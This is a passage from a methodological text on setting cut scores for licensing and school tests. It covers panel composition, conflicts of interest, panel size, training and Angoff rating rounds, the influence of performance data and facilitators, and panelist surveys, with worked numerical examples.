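These interests don't disqualify every teacher or practitioner, since hardly anyone qualified would be left. Fabrey and colleagues say that faculty members may serve, but educators who produce preparation materials for the examination should not. They also warn against giving too many seats to a group of practitioners inclined to "set the bar too high". They cite a proposal by Buckendahl and Davis-Becker to combine recently credentialed practitioners, experienced ones and educators on the panel.

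Balancing the groups helps, but opposing interests may not cancel out. Three lenient educators and three strict practitioners could produce a moderate average, or one persuasive practitioner could win over the others in discussion. It is safer to exclude people with a direct financial interest, and to balance and disclose the interests that come with a job.

Each panelist could answer a few questions before the organisers confirm the seat:

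- Do you teach or sell a course for this examination?
- Does anyone judge your work by its pass rate?
- Will you, a relative or someone you supervise take it in the next two years?
- Would your employer gain or lose if more people passed?

The organisers should record how they handled each "yes", and publish a summary without names if panelists want privacy. Panelists' interests belong in the same record as their qualifications and experience, which organisers should already report under Standard 1.9.

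Morgan would keep members of the policy body off the panel because their presence could inhibit other panelists. Fabrey and colleagues allow a representative of the credentialing organisation to attend certain discussions and, in special cases, serve as a panelist. Morgan's rule is better for a high-stakes test. A board member can still answer questions about the examination without submitting ratings, and a board that later has to approve the cut score won't be reviewing its own member's work.

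Morgan applies the same reasoning to the facilitator, the measurement specialist who runs the meeting. This person should have no stake in the result and shouldn't be any panelist's boss. Morgan even considers subject knowledge a possible disadvantage, because it makes impartiality harder.

### Whether the type of panelist changes the cut score

Quotas matter most if different groups would choose different cut scores. Busch and Jaeger's 1990 study of the National Teacher Examinations, a set of American tests for teachers, considered the type of panelist together with normative information (figures on how test takers perform) and discussion. It makes sense to study these together because figures and discussion can hide a difference between groups. If teachers begin at 60 and professors at 70, and both settle on 65 after seeing the pass rate, the final ratings will show no difference. A comparison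 by type of panelist should therefore include the first-round ratings, made before panelists see the figures or discuss the items.

The National Assessment Governing Board's 2018 policy lists consistency across types of panelist among the evidence that the board should consider. This check is useful, but with a single panel it can detect only large differences between types. The National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017) reports that, after three rounds, the standard deviations of the 1992 panelists' cut scores were between 12.7 and 18.5 points on the NAEP scale for maths and between 7.3 and 17.1 for reading. With a standard deviation of 14, the middle two-thirds of panelists' cut scores cover 28 points, about the distance between the 25th and 50th percentiles of pupils' scores.

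Suppose we compare the 11 teachers on one of those panels with its 6 members of the public. With a standard deviation of 14 in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$SE = 14\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}+\frac{1}{6}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

The two groups would have to differ by about 14 points for us to be fairly confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. A finding of "no significant difference" between teachers and the public on such a panel is therefore weak evidence that they agree. Reports should give the size of the difference and its standard error, and combine several panels where they can.

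If a difference does appear, the organisers still have to find out why. Teachers may know better what pupils can do, or may worry about how a low pass rate will reflect on them. The test form or even the time of day can also cause differences between panels, as discussed earlier for Pitoniak's accountancy panels.

### How many panelists

Adding panelists makes the average more precise, but with diminishing returns. If the panelists' cut scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the judgments are independent, the standard error of the panel's mean is

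$$SE = \frac{6}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Panelists | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 1.5 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point |

Halving the error takes four times as many panelists. For a two-day meeting, going from 9 panelists to 36 adds 54 panelist-days and reduces the error by one point. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many candidates score near the cut score.

The number of panelists needed also depends on the precision of the test. Suppose the test's standard error of measurement, which describes how much one person's score would vary on retesting, is 4 points, and the standard error of the cut score is 2 points with 9 panelists and 1 point with 36. The combined standard error of the gap between a candidate's score and the cut score is then √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points, with 9 panelists and about 4.1 with 36. By this measure, most of the uncertainty about a borderline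 candidate comes from the test, so adding 27 panelists hardly reduces it. However, an error in the cut score moves the line in the same direction for everyone, while measurement error helps some candidates and hurts others.

Morgan suggests at least 10 panelists and at most about 25, so that everyone can take part in the discussion. NAEP panels have usually had 20 to 30 people per grade, divided into two comparable groups. Composition targets may require a larger panel than the standard error does. For example, a programme that wants two panelists from each of six regions needs at least 12, however closely the panelists agree.

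The formula assumes independent judgments, and real panelists hear the same briefing and talk to one another. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of all the cut scores that panelists would give across many repetitions of the study, and ρ is the correlation between two panelists on the same panel. The standard error of the panel's mean then becomes

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With σ = 6 and a correlation of only 0.1 between panelists, the standard error is 2.7 points with 9 panelists, 2.4 with 16 and 2.1 with 36. Adding more panelists can't bring it below about 1.9, because they all share any error that came from the briefing or the discussion.

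Discussion can also make a panel look more precise than it is. The National Academies point out that only the first-round cut scores are independent in the Angoff procedure NAEP used. The standard deviation for the Basic level in eighth-grade maths fell from 28.8 points in the first round to 16.5 in the third. Dividing by the square root of the number of panelists, 20, would give standard errors of 6.4 and 3.7, even though the panel was the same size in both rounds. The narrowing may partly be real improvement, since panelists had seen how pupils performed on the items, and may partly be panelists moving towards the group. The formula can't separate the two.

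A second, independent panel tests more directly whether the cut score is reproducible. *R&D Connections* (2011), published by the American testing organisation ETS, gives this as one reason for using two panels of educators to recommend a passing score for a teacher-licensing test. If the organisers can afford 24 panelists, two independent groups of 12 will usually give the policy body better evidence of reproducibility than one group of 24. The organisers should apply the composition targets to each group as well as to the whole. Otherwise, they can't separate chance variation between the groups' results from the effect of differences in membership.

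### When the panel is out of balance

More panelists won't correct a bias in who attends. In the water-treatment study, 12 of the 20 panelists came from urban plants, which is 60% of the panel but only 35% of the profession. Say that the urban panelists' cut scores average 72 and the others' average 64. The study's plan calls for the median, but the effect is easier to see with means:

$$\text{panel mean} = 0.60 \times 72 + 0.40 \times 64 = 68.8$$

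$$\text{weighted mean} = 0.35 \times 72 + 0.65 \times 64 = 66.8$$

The imbalance adds 2 points to the cut score, which is the excess share of urban panelists (0.25) times the difference between the groups (8). A panel of 200 with the same proportions would give the same 68.8. With whole-number scores, a candidate needs 69 to pass without reweighting and 67 with it, so anyone who scores 67 or 68 passes only if the organisers reweight.

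The panel's makeup can affect the median even more. If the cut scores within each group are close together, the median of this panel is near 72, because urban panelists are the majority. With 7 urban panelists and 13 rural ones, it would be near 64. A median protects the result from one extreme panelist, but not when two groups disagree and the wrong one has the majority.

There is a reasonable case for reweighting. If the aim was to estimate what the whole profession would recommend, the weighted mean comes closer, and survey researchers routinely make similar adjustments. The loss of precision is small here, with the standard error rising from about 1.3 points to 1.5 if judgments are independent and the standard deviation within each group is 6. The 8-point gap between the groups also looks too large to be chance, since it is nearly three times its standard error of 2.7.

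But reweighting would count each rural panelist about 2.8 times as much as each urban one, and the eight who came may differ from the eighteen who declined. Perhaps only the larger rural plants could spare anyone. The organisers would then be giving extra influence to an unusual group and presenting its view as that of rural operators in general. Reweighting also can't undo the effect of the discussion. If the urban majority persuaded some rural panelists to raise their ratings, the rural average of 64 is higher than it would have been in a balanced panel. The organisers could repeat the calculation with first-round ratings to see how much the discussion changed the result.

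The choice of weights is itself a judgment. The 35% is a share of operators. If urban plants serve 80% of the state's residents, weighting by residents served gives 0.80 × 72 + 0.20 × 64, or 70.4, so the correction now raises the original 68.8 instead of lowering it. The plan should therefore specify the weights as well as the combining rule. Fabrey and colleagues describe equal weighting as common practice, which is why they want the panel's balance to be right before the meeting.

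Before choosing any weights, the organisers should ask why the groups disagree. Urban panelists may have imagined the borderline operator working with more complex equipment, which would mean the performance level description was too vague about the job. Changing the weights won't settle what the licence is supposed to cover. The board might need to clarify the description and collect new ratings, or consider separate licences for large and small plants.

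If the plan set weights in advance, the organisers should use them. Otherwise they should report the cut score under the original rule, show the weighted figures next to it and tell the board about the shortfall in rural panelists. The board can then adjust the recommendation openly and give its reasons. If many candidates scored 67 or 68, it would be better to pay for a second meeting with more rural operators than to argue about weights.

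## Training panelists and managing the rating rounds

A well-balanced panel can still produce a poor cut score if its members misunderstand the task. One panelist may rate what a new colleague ought to know, and another may enter 7 when the form requires 70. Training should catch such mistakes before any rating counts, and the rating rounds should produce enough evidence to explain later why panelists changed their minds.

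### From the purpose to the borderline test taker

Training starts with the purpose of the test and what happens to people who fail it. If the organisers leave this vague, panelists make their own assumptions. Katz (2019), in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, describes a 2005 study by Ferdous and Plake, who grouped panelists by whether they had set high, medium or low cut scores and compared what they said in focus groups. Panelists with the lowest cut scores said they had considered what the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law on school accountability, required of tests, while those with higher cut scores had not. A sentence in the briefing about whether the Act was relevant might have led all the panelists to treat it the same way. The organisers should keep the text of the briefing, an attendance list, and the panelists' questions with the answers they got.

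Next, panelists take the test, or a good part of it, under the candidates' time limit and without an answer key. An item looks much easier when the right answer is marked, and someone who reads the test at leisure won't notice that candidates run out of time. Panelists then mark their own answers and discuss what made the items hard. Katz wants them to talk about the knowledge and skill each item requires, because these sessions can easily turn into a critique of the test.

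Panelists' own mistakes can affect their ratings. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had panelists answer and then rate 45 items, and found significantly lower ratings on the items they had answered incorrectly. The lower ratings may be partly justified, since an item that an expert misses is probably hard for beginners too. But Clauser and Hambleton (2014) warn that items on unfamiliar content can seem harder than they are, so requiring everyone to rate every item may lower the passing score. A pump specialist who has forgotten her chemistry may underrate a recent trainee's chances on a chemistry question. The organisers should keep each panelist's answers, under a code number to avoid embarrassment, and check whether the items a panelist missed are also the ones they rated much lower than the other panelists did.

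The panel then uses the performance level description to agree on what the borderline test taker knows and can do. Otherwise, two panelists can agree about an item and still rate it differently because they have different people in mind. Katz recommends that each statement give both a skill and its level, as in "knowledge of common French idioms". In the water-treatment study, "understands chlorination" is too vague to help panelists rate a dosing question. "Can work out a routine chlorine dose from the flow rate, but needs help when water quality changes suddenly" is more useful. The statements should also cover the whole test, because people tend to give more weight to stated information than to implied information. If the description has six lines about chemistry and one about pumps, panelists may forget how little the borderline operator knows about pumps.

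It helps panelists to think of real people. *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges* (Peabody, 2014) describes an online training session in which physicians on a certification panel were asked to think of a colleague who lacked the knowledge for certification, and then of one who was barely qualified. Panelists will think of different colleagues, so they should each write down a few things those colleagues can't do and compare their lists before rating begins.

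The record from this step is the agreed description and every later change, with the time it was made. If two half-panels write their own descriptions, the organisers should keep both, because differences between them may have caused a gap between the cut scores. Peabody suggests this as a possible explanation for differences between three groups of panelists in a 2002 experiment, discussed below.

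### Instruction, practice and the readiness check

Panelists using the Angoff method have to estimate what a borderline test taker *would* do, but many start rating what that person *should* do. Katz cites a 2005 study in which McGinty took notes on panelists' discussions and found that they were particularly confused about which parts of their task were policy decisions and which called for their expertise. For example, every operator should know how to respond to a chlorine leak, so a panelist might rate a question about leaks at 0.95 even if only 60 in 100 borderline operators would get it right. Judgments about what operators should know belong in the performance level description, which the policy body has already approved.

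A facilitator can make the task more concrete by asking panelists to imagine 100 borderline operators and say how many would answer correctly. The instructions should also mention guessing. Blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on a question with four options, so a rating below 0.25 makes sense only if a wrong option is especially tempting.

Katz outlines two ways panelists may arrive at a rating. They may compare the wording of the description with the demands of the item. For example, if the borderline pupil can do routine calculations with whole numbers and the item uses decimals, they estimate how much harder the decimals make it. Or they may remember similar people attempting similar problems and estimate how often those people succeeded. In experiments on probability judgments outside testing, Nilsson, Olsson and Juslin compared five mathematical models, and the one based on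 remembered cases fitted people's answers best. If standard setting works the same way, panelists need plenty of relevant memories, and training should help them recall them. Katz says the theory still needs research on actual panels. Interviewing panelists won't be enough to test it, because people can describe only the mental steps they are aware of.

Practice ratings let panelists make their early mistakes on items that don't count. The practice set should run from very easy to very hard. Panelists rate the items alone, hear the reasons for the highest and lowest ratings, see how test takers did, and rate the items again. Iyioke (2013) compared two kinds of training for the Angoff method and concluded that instruction and practice activities were more effective than feedback in both. The organisers should save the practice ratings, which may show that a panelist was confused before the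 real ratings began.

Before the live ratings begin, panelists commonly complete a survey on whether the training was adequate. That is worth having, but people can feel ready and still be wrong about the task, so a readiness check should include a few questions with right answers. For the water-treatment panel, using a scale from 0 to 100, these could be:

- The borderline operator has a 70% chance on an item. What do you enter?
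- Is an item with a rating of 20 easy or hard for this person?
- You rate all hundred items at 65. What cut score have you recommended?
- A colleague says that every safe operator must know this. Is that enough to justify a rating of 100?

The answers are 70, hard, 65 and no. Even highly trained people get such simple things wrong. In one of Peabody's studies, a physician rated all 120 items on a ten-point scale instead of a hundred-point one, so Peabody had to remove those ratings. Five others made the same mistake on one to three items each. He multiplied those ratings by ten, which is probably what they meant, but it would have been better to find the confusion before it affected the data.

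Anyone who gets a question wrong should have more instruction and another try. The plan should specify what happens if they fail again, for example that they can join the discussion but their ratings won't count. The organisers should keep the answers, a note of any extra training, and each panelist's statement that they were ready, signed and time-stamped before the first live rating.

### How well people can judge borderline performance

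Good training may not be enough if the task is beyond most people. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils, 724 in total, would perform on each item of a 50-item district-wide science test. The teachers were more accurate about their pupils as a whole than about the borderline group, but they weren't very accurate about either. If teachers struggle with children they see every day, panelists who have to imagine a borderline candidate will probably struggle too.

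This was one test in one district, so it doesn't show that nobody can learn the task. Katz also cites a 2003 review by Hambleton and colleagues, which found that teachers and item writers are fairly good at ranking items by difficulty, even when they can't say exactly how difficult each one is. But an Angoff cut score depends on the level of the ratings, and a panelist can rank the items correctly and still rate every one too low.

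How much the errors matter depends on whether they cancel out. If a panelist's ratings on a hundred-item test are each off by 0.1, randomly up or down, the typical error in that panelist's cut score is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1 \text{ point}$$

If every rating is 0.1 too low, the cut score will be 10 points too low. Findings differ on whether panelists tend to rate too low or too high. According to Peabody's review, Impara and Plake found that panelists typically underestimate borderline candidates, while Goodwin found in 1999 that they were more likely to overestimate them. Shepard reported in 1995 that panelists underestimate success on easy items and overestimate it on hard ones. That pattern would make the cut score too low on a test made mostly of easy items.

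The studies may disagree because they defined the borderline group differently. To check a panel's accuracy, an analyst has to choose real candidates to represent the borderline, and that choice already assumes roughly where the cut score should be. The analyst can use an existing pass mark to select the group, but a board that is replacing its pass mark may not want to rely on it.

### First ratings and feedback

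In the first live round, panelists work alone and submit their ratings before seeing anyone else's. Because only these ratings are independent, the organisers should save every item rating, with its time and the panelist's code, and prevent anyone from overwriting it. Peabody's software locked the first rating before it displayed any feedback.

Panelists then usually see how their cut scores compare with the others' and how test takers performed on the items. They need to know which test takers the performance figures describe. *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, a Cambridge Assessment study, points out that performance data refer to all candidates, while the panel is supposed to judge minimally competent ones. If the average score on a hundred-item test is 75, the proportions of candidates who answered each item correctly add up to 75. A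 panelist who copies those proportions as estimates will recommend a cut score of 75, which on many tests would fail about half the candidates.

A conditional p-value describes the right group more closely. It is the percentage of people exactly at the current pass mark expected to answer an item correctly. Peabody calculated this figure, P<sub>i</sub>, for each item i with the Rasch formula used earlier for the Bookmark method, setting θ to the ability level at the current pass mark.

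But copying these figures has a problem of its own. Added up over the whole test, they give the expected score of someone at the current pass mark:

$$\sum_i P_i = \text{current cut score}$$

If the current cut score is 62, a panelist who adopts all the figures will recommend 62. If the board convened the panel because it doubted that score, it would get the same score back with apparent expert support. The facilitator should explain where the figures come from, and the organisers should keep the exact file that panelists saw.

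Organisers can also point out inconsistencies in a panelist's own ratings, such as rating an item as easier than another when most candidates miss the first and get the second right. *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure (2013)* notes that experts often recommend this kind of feedback, although few experiments have tested it.

### What panelists do with performance data

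Much of the experimental evidence comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops examinations for American doctors. In 2002 three of its researchers, Clauser, Swanson and Harik, compared the initial and final ratings of panelists in three groups. According to Peabody, discussion brought the ratings within each group closer together, but the correlation between the ratings and the items' actual difficulty stayed at its pre-training level and rose only after the panelists saw performance data. In 2009 Clauser, Harik and others again found that discussion improved agreement but not accuracy.

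These results suggest that training and discussion do little for accuracy, and that most of the improvement comes from the data shown to panelists. Those data may have helped panelists understand what borderline candidates can do, or panelists may simply have moved their ratings towards the figures. Real data can't show which explanation is right, because the ratings would get closer to actual performance either way.

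In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave panelists some false data to see whether they would use their expertise to test the figures. The first study randomly raised or lowered the figures for about half the items by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations. Those changes turned out to be fairly small in practice, so the second study paired half the items with the results of other items. In both studies, panelists changed their ratings substantially whether the data were accurate or not. If they had been using their expertise to test the figures, they should have resisted the false ones more.

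Warning panelists about false data helped only a little. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, reused the altered data with three new panels. They told panelists about the earlier study, warned them that some of the figures were false, and asked them to use only figures they believed. The new panels relied on the data less, according to Peabody, but the accuracy of the figures still made little difference to how much they changed their ratings.

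Peabody found a more extreme case by accident. Someone had reversed the formula for the conditional p-values, so an item that 93% of borderline candidates were expected to answer correctly appeared with a figure of 7%. The 46 physicians in the study rated 120 items online and on their own, and saw the false figure for each item before giving a final rating. The average correlation between their ratings and the false figures rose from −0.10 to 0.21. Individual correlations rose by at least 0.1 for 36 physicians, and six ended above 0.6.

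Peabody concluded that the physicians other than those six had almost entirely ignored the false data, but that is hard to reconcile with 36 of them moving noticeably towards it. He also found no significant change in the average rating. But reversing the figures makes easy items look hard and hard items look easy, so panelists could follow the false data item by item and still arrive at nearly the same cut score. The physicians never met to discuss their ratings, so pressure from other panelists can't explain the movement.

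Accurate data can have large effects too. *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores* (Margolis and Clauser, 2014) examined 18 panels for three medical licensing examinations. The cut score changed significantly in every panel after panelists saw examinee performance data, and the fail rate changed by more than a trivial amount in most of the exercises.

Panels can still benefit from seeing data, because panelists who have only their own estimates may be badly wrong, as Impara and Plake's teachers were. But the data need at least as much checking as the ratings. A second analyst who worked out one or two items by hand would have caught the reversed formula. The final report should also give the cut score before and after the panel saw the data, so the board knows how much the data changed the recommendation.

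### Discussion and impact data

Discussion works best on the items where panelists disagree most. The panelists with the highest and lowest ratings each explain what they think the borderline test taker would find easy or hard. Everyone then rates the items again in private, and nobody has to change their ratings. If panelists write a short reason for their extreme ratings before the discussion starts, the organisers will have a record of their reasoning that the rest of the panel hasn't influenced.

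The Cambridge Assessment study warns that panelists may feel pressure to conform to the group at this stage. To reduce the pressure, the facilitator can display ratings without names and ask senior people to speak last. A young operator is unlikely to disagree after the head of the state's largest plant has called an item easy.

Agreement among panelists isn't good evidence of accuracy, even without social pressure. Peabody describes two studies from 2013 in which Clauser, Mee and Margolis randomly divided panelists into groups. The groups' initial ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the actual difficulty of the items. Experts seem to share some mistaken ideas about what makes an item hard.

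In the water-treatment study, panelists see impact data after the second round. Pass rates don't show whether a borderline operator can calculate a chlorine dose, so a panelist who changes a rating at this point is probably reacting to the consequences. The organisers should therefore store the ratings from before and after separately and ask panelists to explain any changes. The board can then see whether the panel lowered the cut score because it had misjudged the items or because too many people would fail.

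Showing panelists the results of several possible cut scores also helps. In this study, 90 out of 1,000 candidates usually score between 62 and 67, so moving the cut score from 68 to 62 would raise the pass rate by nine percentage points. A table with each score from 58 to 74 lets panelists see this. If the slide shows only their current cut score and its fail rate, they are likely to focus on whether that rate is too high.

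Panelists then submit their final ratings privately, and the analyst applies the combining rule from the plan. The facilitator shouldn't ask for a show of hands at the end, because that would reveal the private ratings.

### The facilitator, the script and the observer

The facilitator can influence the cut score without recommending one. Asking "Would anyone like to come down a little?" encourages panelists to lower their ratings, especially just after they have seen the pass rates. So does spending ten minutes questioning the high ratings and two on the low ones. Even a neutral facilitator has to answer unexpected questions, and an offhand answer may be what panelists remember.

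In the experiment by Mee and colleagues, panelists relied less on the same data when the instructions changed, which is evidence that wording matters. Katz also cites Michael Zieky's 2001 observation that small details of how organisers instruct panelists and describe the study can profoundly affect the outcome.

A script limits this influence by fixing the wording of the briefing, the rating instructions, the explanation of the data and the prompts for discussion. For instance, the facilitator might always ask, "Could we hear from someone with a high rating, and then from someone with a low one?", switching the order from one item to the next. The script should include answers to likely questions, such as what pass marks other states use. If a new question comes up, the facilitator gives the answer to everyone and someone writes it down.

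The observer checks whether the facilitator follows the script. This should be someone who doesn't report to the facilitator and has no preferred cut score. An entry in the observer's log might read:

> At 14:20, a panelist asked if 70 was too high. The facilitator said that most states are in the mid-60s. This wasn't in the script.

An auditor could then compare ratings from before and after 14:20. Without the entry, a drop from 70 to 66 would look like the result of careful discussion. The observer should also note how long each panelist speaks, when people leave the room, and whether the panel hurries through the last items. Under the testing Standards, organisers should explain how panelists may have influenced one another, which is difficult to do from memory.

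Someone independent should read the facilitator's script first, because any bias in it will be repeated at every meeting. An observer may also miss subtle cues from the facilitator, such as a raised eyebrow. Running two half-panels with different facilitators provides another check, but if the cut scores differ, it will be hard to tell whether the facilitators or the panelists caused the difference. Using the same facilitator for both removes that ambiguity, but may push both groups in the same direction. For a high-stakes test, two facilitators with the same script seem preferable, because a difference between the half-panels can at least be noticed, while the influence of a shared facilitator could go undetected.

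### Better understanding or conformity

Consider five panelists on a hundred-item test whose cut scores move closer together after a discussion:

| Panelist | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| B | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| C | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 67 | −3 |
| E | 74 | 68 | −6 |
| Mean | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 | 1.6 | −4.7 |

The recommended cut score is still 66, but the panel now looks much more certain of it. Dividing each standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 2.8 points before the discussion and 0.7 after it. Everyone has moved exactly three-quarters of the way to the mean. They may have moved because they sorted out a misunderstanding about the borderline operator, or because they didn't want to stand out.

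Margolis (2011), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, views similar changes more favourably. She found that the standard deviation fell in all 18 panels after panelists saw performance data, while the cut scores didn't consistently move in one direction. She counts both findings as procedural evidence of validity, and argues that the lack of a consistent direction suggests panelists weren't simply following the data.

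Convergence alone can't support that view, as the example shows, because conformity would also reduce the standard deviation. The lack of a consistent direction isn't strong evidence either. If one panel starts above the score that the data imply and another starts below it, copying the data will lower the first panel's cut score and raise the second's.

Item-level ratings are more informative. Panelist A's cut score went up by 6 points. Perhaps the panel had clarified that borderline operators can do routine dosing calculations, and A raised the ratings on 20 dosing items by 0.30 each. Or A may have raised all hundred ratings by 0.06:

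$$20 \times 0.30 = 100 \times 0.06 = 6$$

The increase on the dosing items has an identifiable reason, and the observer should have logged when the panel discussed it. The small increase on every item looks more like someone working backwards from a total. Panelist E's reductions should have a different reason, because learning that operators can do dosing calculations doesn't justify lowering a rating. Even a change on the right items could be deference if A merely copied E's ratings, so A's written reasons from before and after the discussion are worth comparing.

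To check whether the discussion made the ratings more accurate, the analyst can also compare them with performance data that the panel hasn't yet seen. The analyst should calculate the average gap between each rating and the actual result as well as the correlation, because adding 0.06 to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged. The water-treatment plan doesn't allow for this check, since the panel discusses the items and sees their difficulties between the same two rounds. The organisers would need to collect another set of ratings after the discussion and before showing the data. This would take more of the panel's time, but the organisers could limit the extra ratings to a sample of items and have the reviewers approve the change before the meeting.

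The organisers could show panelists the results for a randomly chosen half of the items and hold back the rest. If panelists have learned something general about borderline operators, their ratings should improve on both halves. If their ratings improve only on the items whose results they saw, that would suggest they copied the results. Some weeks later, panelists could re-rate a few items at home, without seeing their earlier ratings or the group's. If a panelist's ratings return to their original level, the discussion probably didn't convince them, though they may have forgotten some of it.

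Pitoniak published the time the Direct Consensus method took and each panelist's cut scores by round, so readers can see who moved and by how much. Many of the checks above also need the ratings for individual items. If those are missing or suggest conformity, the organisers should give the board both standard errors, 2.8 points from the first round and 0.7 from the last. A board that sees only the 0.7 may think the panel has ruled out a cut score of 63, even though two of the five panelists set theirs below that in the first round.

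## Surveying the panelists

The ratings can show that panelists moved closer together, but not whether someone gave up arguing or never understood who the borderline test taker was. Organisers can ask panelists about this directly, and usually survey them twice, after training and at the end of the meeting.

### When to ask

Panelists complete the training survey after learning the method and, in most studies, taking the test themselves. Cizek and colleagues describe it as a check on whether panelists have had enough training, understand the main ideas and expect to be able to apply the method. It complements the readiness check by showing what panelists feel unsure about.

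Someone has to read the answers before the ratings begin, because a week later they could only help explain why the study went wrong. With 15 panelists and six questions, an assistant can count the answers during a coffee break. If four panelists say they can't picture the borderline operator, the facilitator can go back to the performance level description that morning.

In Pitoniak's study of accountants, some panelists thought candidates should get about 75% of the items right, apparently because they took this to be the examination's policy. The facilitators discovered this belief while the morning panel was using the Direct Consensus method. It had already affected the ratings, and the panel agreed on 34 items out of 46, or 74%. In the afternoon, the facilitators noticed the same belief much earlier and dealt with it, and the other panel agreed on 30 out of 45, or 67%. Pitoniak surveyed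 the panelists only at the end of the day. A question after training, such as "Do you know of any rule about the percentage candidates need?", might have revealed the belief before anyone rated an item.

The final survey usually comes too late for more training, but it can help the policy body decide how much to trust the recommendation. Reading the forms before the panelists go home is still useful, because the organisers can ask about puzzling answers.

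Panelists' thinking can change between the two surveys. In *What are panelists thinking when they participate in standard-setting studies?*, Skorupski and Hambleton (2005) gave panelists questionnaires at several points in the study. According to Katz, they tracked changes in panelists' understanding of the level descriptions and the process, and in their confidence in their own judgment. They also asked about the influence of the study materials, the other panelists and the item difficulties and, after the second round, how panelists had been arriving at their ratings.

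Surveying panelists after each round helps because people forget having been confused. A panelist who was lost in the first round and caught up in the second may honestly report at the end that the task was clear, leaving the organisers with no explanation for the odd first-round ratings. Two or three questions per round would take a few minutes.

### What to ask

Cizek and colleagues print a sample form for the final survey. It has 14 statements, each with "Agree" and "Disagree" boxes, and a space for comments. Thirteen cover four subjects, and the last column suggests a more searching question on each subject.

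| Subject | What the specimen form covers | A more searching question |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether the orientation, explanations, practice, test-taking, level descriptions and discussions made the task clear, and whether the panelist could fill in the rating sheets accurately | Whom did you picture when you rated an item? |
| Fairness of discussion | Whether there was enough time, and whether everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute | Did you hold back an opinion? If so, why? |
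| Information used | Whether the discussions after each round and the distribution of scores were helpful | Which of these changed your ratings, and on which items? |
| Confidence | Whether the final cut scores are defensible and appropriate | What are the lowest and highest cut scores you could defend? |

The remaining statement is about the facilities and the food. It is reasonable to include, but the organisers shouldn't combine all 14 answers into one satisfaction score, since a high rating for lunch would then offset a low rating for a confusing explanation.

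Agreement with any statement on the form counts as favourable, so a tired panelist who ticks "Agree" for every statement gives the meeting an entirely favourable evaluation. A few statements worded the other way, such as "I was still unsure what a rating meant when I began", would make this easier to spot. The statement about confidence also combines two judgements, because a panelist may think the cut score is appropriate but doubt that the board could defend it.

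Panelists may call information "helpful" without having used it. Pitoniak gave panelists a list of possible influences, including the item statistics, the other panelists and their own experience, and asked them to circle everything that had influenced the passing score. An analyst can compare these answers with the changes in the ratings. If a panelist reports ignoring the item difficulties but has ratings that moved towards those difficulties on almost every item, the data may have had more influence than the panelist realised.

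The question about the lowest and highest defensible scores is useful because panelists can mean different things by "confident". If the recommended cut score is 66 and five of the 15 panelists wouldn't defend anything below 68, the board should know that, even if all 15 ticked the box for confidence.

### Scales and names

Cizek and colleagues use agree/disagree boxes because panel meetings are long and tiring, and panelists leave fewer answers blank on an easy form. They also suggest a four-point scale, from "Strongly Disagree" (1) to "Strongly Agree" (4), which gives finer detail and lets the organisers calculate averages.

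The finer scale is worth having, but an average can conceal the very people the organisers are looking for. Suppose 15 panelists respond to "I understood the rating task". On one panel, twelve choose 4 and three choose 1. On another, six choose 4 and nine choose 3:

$$\frac{12 \times 4 + 3 \times 1}{15} = \frac{6 \times 4 + 9 \times 3}{15} = 3.4$$

The averages are the same, but three members of the first panel didn't understand what they were doing. Agree/disagree boxes would have revealed the difference, because 12 members of the first panel would have agreed, compared with all 15 of the second. With a graded scale, the organisers should therefore look at how many people chose each answer.

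Deciding whether to ask for names is harder. Panelists may be more candid on an anonymous form, but the organisers then can't connect their answers with their ratings. In Pitoniak's study, for example, an accountant who had supervised no new accountants in the previous two years set the highest individual cut score on the morning's Direct Consensus panel, 35, and never changed it. Readers might want to know how well the accountant thought they understood the borderline candidate, but the survey was confidential, so the published answers can't be matched to the ratings.

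A code number solves most of this problem. *Examining Panelist Data from a Bilingual Standard Setting Study*, by Rodeck, Chin and colleagues, describes 39 educators who set cut scores for a ninth-grade mathematics test, 20 for the English version and 19 for the French one. The panelists chose their own identification numbers and used them on both the rating forms and the final survey, so the researchers could link the two without knowing who anyone was.

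In the English-speaking group, panelists who felt less comfortable in the first round changed their cut scores more in the second, while in the French-speaking group they changed them less. The model had seven predictors and only 39 people, so neither pattern is secure. Still, the results suggest caution about treating discomfort as a sign that someone's ratings are unreliable.

For most studies, a named training survey and a coded final survey seem a good combination. Names on the training survey let the facilitator see who needs help before the ratings begin. The final survey can use codes because nobody running the meeting needs to know who thought it was unfair. On a small panel, the organisers should also leave out questions about employer or experience, since one or two such details can identify a person.

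### When some panelists misunderstood

Consider a study with 15 panelists, a hundred-item test and a plan to average the final cut scores. On the final survey, twelve panelists describe the borderline candidate correctly. The other three say they pictured someone who would clearly fail, which would have led them to rate the items too low. The twelve have an average cut score of 68 and the three an average of 58:

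$$\frac{12 \times 68 + 3 \times 58}{15} = 66.0$$

Without the three panelists who did not understand the task, the cut score would be two points higher, at 68.0. A report could truthfully state that 80% of the panel understood the task and still omit this effect.

It is tempting to leave them out, since they were answering a different question. But if the organisers decide this after seeing the ratings, someone who wants a high cut score can look hard for confusion among the panelists with low ratings and never check the others. The plan should therefore contain a rule like this one:

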